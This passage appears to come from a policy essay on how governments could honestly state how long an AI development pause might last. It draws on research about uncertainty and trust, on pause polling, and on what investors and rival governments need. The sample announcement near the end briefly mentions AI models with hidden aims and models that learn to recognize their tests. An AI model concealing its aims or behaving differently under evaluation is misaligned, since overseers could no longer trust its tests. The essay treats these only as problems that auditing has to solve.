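A false date also disrupts plans that depend on it. Suppose governments announce a ten-year pause and fund chip inspectors and alignment researchers for ten years. If the true chance of finishing by then is 50%, the inspectors' contracts are as likely as not to run out while the limit is still needed. Researchers might also avoid projects that take 15 years, including ones that would have worked. Officials can limit this damage by planning privately for a longer wait, but then their budget won't match the date they announced.

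### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Officials often assume that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

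The table combines the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best estimate with a numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| An explicit statement in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

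People noticed the range and trusted the number slightly less, which is reasonable, but their opinion of its source hardly changed. Vague words reduced trust more than the range did. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

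A government can apparently give a very wide range for the length of a pause without much loss of trust in the number, provided it also gives a best estimate. In one experiment, readers were told that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of the range was more than 12 times the bottom, but trust in the number did not fall significantly. It did fall when readers saw the same range without a best estimate. Calling the figure "estimated" was not enough to make people see it as uncertain, so the public will probably treat "an estimated ten years" the same as "ten years".

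All these texts concerned facts about the present or past, and van der Bles and colleagues caution that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. They also never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. If a government benefits from being candid about how long a pause might last, the benefit probably comes years later, when it doesn't have to explain a broken promise.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) is broader, covering 68 experiments on 38,947 people. It distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, each of which would arise in an estimate of how long a pause will last.

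| Kind of uncertainty | Example for a pause | Usual effect on trust or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Range or probability | "An even chance within 15 years" | Positive or none |
| Known gap in knowledge | "Nobody can yet detect every hidden aim" | Mixed |
| Disagreement among experts | "Some say 5 years and others say 100" | Mostly negative |
| Unknown unknowns | "We may find obstacles that nobody has thought of" | Mixed, with very few studies |

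The pattern has exceptions. Gustafson and Rice list a 1995 study in which a range made people trust the source more but consider it less expert, although they write that ranges and probabilities never had negative effects. They also list one study in which disagreement among experts improved people's view of the state of the science.

Some of the experiments concerned estimates about the future, so they are more comparable to estimating how long a pause will last. In one study of earthquake risk, people trusted scientists more when the estimate came with an explanation of its limits. In a climate change study by Howe and colleagues, giving a numerical range increased agreement and credibility, but the gain disappeared when the message also mentioned gaps in knowledge. That result is discouraging because a truthful statement about a pause has to mention such gaps.

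A later analysis is slightly less favourable to ranges. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. They found that ranges and similar technical uncertainty did not affect credibility but lowered agreement with the message by 0.15 standard deviations. Disagreement among experts lowered agreement by 0.12. Admitting gaps and limits in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 and had no clear effect on agreement. People may therefore still trust a government that is candid about uncertainty but be a little less willing to do what it proposes.

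Gustafson and Rice considered only experiments in which the uncertainty appeared within a single message. The main argument for candour concerns what happens when the public hears a promise and then, years later, hears that it has failed, so most of this research can't settle it.

### Whether a candid estimate would lose the public

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% said AI development is moving too fast. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a March Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that development needs to slow down. In a 2025 poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, though the wording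 probably raised that figure because few people would choose getting it wrong.

These questions measure unease about speed. Fewer pollsters have asked about a halt, and the wording varies.

- Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025. The question said that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". It then asked, "Do you support or oppose this idea?" In all, 67% were in favor, 16% were against and 17% were not sure.
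- Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) puts support for "an immediate pause on development until safety is proven" at just under two-thirds. The 64% in the institute's press release that October may come from the same survey, so it would be a mistake to count them as two findings.

Both questions describe conditional pauses, and majorities supported them without being given a date. That is a mildly encouraging sign that a pause could keep public support if its likely length were discussed candidly. But Verasight's question also called the pause temporary, and its condition was new regulation, which legislators could pass within a year or two. Respondents may have pictured a short pause, since they weren't told that proving safety might take decades.

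People may also back a pause mainly because a survey offers them nothing milder. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June survey in which most of the 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban or leaving companies alone. The institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, says that voters want advanced AI to be "stoppable", which is a much weaker demand than stopping it for 15 years.

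None of these results compares a conditional pause with a fixed-term one. A pollster could do so by showing each of four groups a different version of the same proposal: a ten-year pause, a pause until researchers meet named requirements, that conditional pause with an estimated range for how long it will last, or that conditional pause with a warning that researchers may never meet the requirements. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two versions would take about 1,500 people in each group. The pollster could then ask everyone whether they would support the proposal if ten years had passed without success, which is what campaigners most need to know.

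Only a rough calculation is possible for now. If giving a range lowers agreement by 0.15 standard deviations, the average effect Guo and colleagues found, support of 67% would fall to about 61%. This assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and that a result from other topics applies to AI. The comparison with a promise of ten years also assumes that the six points are never regained and that the promise has an even chance of failing. After the tenth year, the promise would then leave less support on average than the range if breaking it lowered support by more than 12 points. The Italian survey makes such a loss plausible but does not measure it.

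A campaigner who has 52% support and needs a majority next month may still be unwilling to lose six points by telling people how long a pause might last. The honest response is to ask for a smaller pause that people will support when they know how long it might last.

### The charge that a pause is a permanent ban

Opponents will say that a pause without an end date amounts to a ban. PauseAI answers that it would state clearly when development should resume, and that it wants to stop only the largest general models. These points only partly answer the objection, because a clear condition can be impossible to meet, and exempting small models does not help people who want better large ones.

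Supporters should admit that the pause could last indefinitely if nobody finds a solution, and say how likely they think that is. They can then explain that it differs from a ban because it has requirements that developers can work towards, a fixed review date and a rule for what happens if the reviewers can't agree. If supporters would not lift the pause even after developers had met every requirement, opponents are right to call it a ban.

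Setting an end date does not fully protect supporters from this charge either. If the government extended a ten-year pause once, opponents could say that it never meant to end the pause and cite the broken promise as evidence.

### What investors and other governments can plan around

Investors have a better reason than most people to ask for the date when a pause will end. A company deciding whether to build a data center wants to know whether it will be able to train new models there in 2030. But an invented date could lead it to invest in the wrong facility. The probability that the pause will be over by then is more useful, since investors already decide whether to fund drugs and oil wells that may fail.

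A government can also give firm dates for anything it controls, though not for researchers' discoveries. It can promise not to raise the limit before 2029, to review the requirements on a certain day and to announce any increase six months ahead, and investors could plan around all three promises.

Rival governments need to know how long they are bound. With a review date and a notice period for withdrawal, they know when they can next object or leave, without relying on a forecast. They might still prefer a fixed end date, because it is easier to defend at home and doesn't depend on a judge whom the other side might influence. But Finke warns that if the end date is known, everyone also knows when to have a training run ready.

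PauseAI argues that pausing until AI is provably safe also removes the fear of being overtaken. During a pause with a fixed end date, less careful developers could catch up and then build something dangerous when it ended, whereas under PauseAI's proposal nobody could resume unsafely. This holds only if everyone complies and the requirement establishes safety. A government that doubts either condition will want the option to withdraw, whether or not the agreement names an end date.

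### A bad statement and a better one

A government announcing a pause might be tempted to say this:

> We are pausing the development of advanced AI for ten years. In that time, our best scientists will make it safe, and then development will resume.

The statement does not explain what "safe" means or who will decide. It also commits the government to resume after ten years and to have solved the problem by then. If researchers have not succeeded, the government will have to break one of those commitments.

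Saying "Nobody knows how long this will take" is more truthful but not much better, because it gives people nothing to plan with. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, purely verbal statements of uncertainty also reduced trust the most.

The following version uses invented numbers:

> From today, nobody in our countries may train an AI model above the agreed limit. You can keep using the AI products you have now. We will raise the limit by one step when independent assessors confirm that three requirements have been met. First, inspectors must be able to detect any training run above the limit. Second, developers must be able to protect their models from theft. Third, auditors must find at least nine in ten of the aims hidden in test models, rarely accuse harmless ones, and find no dangerous aim in the new model. We expect to meet the first two requirements within five years. The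 third needs a discovery, so we cannot promise a date. Our assessors see an even chance of meeting all three within 15 years. Their range is 5 to 40 years, with a 10% chance that we finish sooner and a 20% chance that we take longer or never succeed. These figures are judgements, not measurements. We will review the limit on 1 December 2028 and publish the evidence three months earlier. If auditors can reliably find concealed aims by then, we will shorten our estimate. If models have learned to recognize our tests, we will lengthen it. If ten years pass without success, we would expect to need about 15 more. If the review ends without a decision, the limit will stay where it is until the next review.

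The sentence about 15 more years is likely to be the least popular, and a press officer would probably try to remove it, but it should stay because it prepares people for the estimate to lengthen if research fails. The figure applies if the assessors see a one-in-three chance of success within 10 years and a two-in-three chance within 25. If the first 10 years fail, two-thirds of the original probability remains and half of that lies before year 25, so there is an even chance of success within 15 more years.

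These numbers could make ignorance look like knowledge, and the sentence calling them judgements may not prevent that. But people will form some expectation whatever the government says, and the Italian survey suggests that they will react against that expectation later. Publishing the numbers at least lets people see when and why the assessors change their minds.

Disagreement among the assessors is harder to convey. Suppose half of them think the work has an even chance of taking less than 5 years, and the other half think it has an even chance of taking less than 100. Assuming a constant rate of success in each case, their pooled forecast gives even odds of finishing within about 16 years, which nobody on the panel believes. The research reviewed by Gustafson and Rice implies that announcing the split would reduce trust somewhat, but a government that announces only "16 years" hides the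 most important thing it knows. It should say that the assessors are divided and give both figures, even if a less honest statement would be more popular.

Claims about the benefit of waiting need similar care. The online discussion showed that "25% better odds of survival" could mean two very different things. If the chance of survival starts at 1%, adding 25 percentage points raises it to 26%, while increasing it by a quarter raises it to only 1.25%. A government that wants people to accept a long wait should state the chance of survival it expects with the pause and without it, and how much its experts disagree about both.
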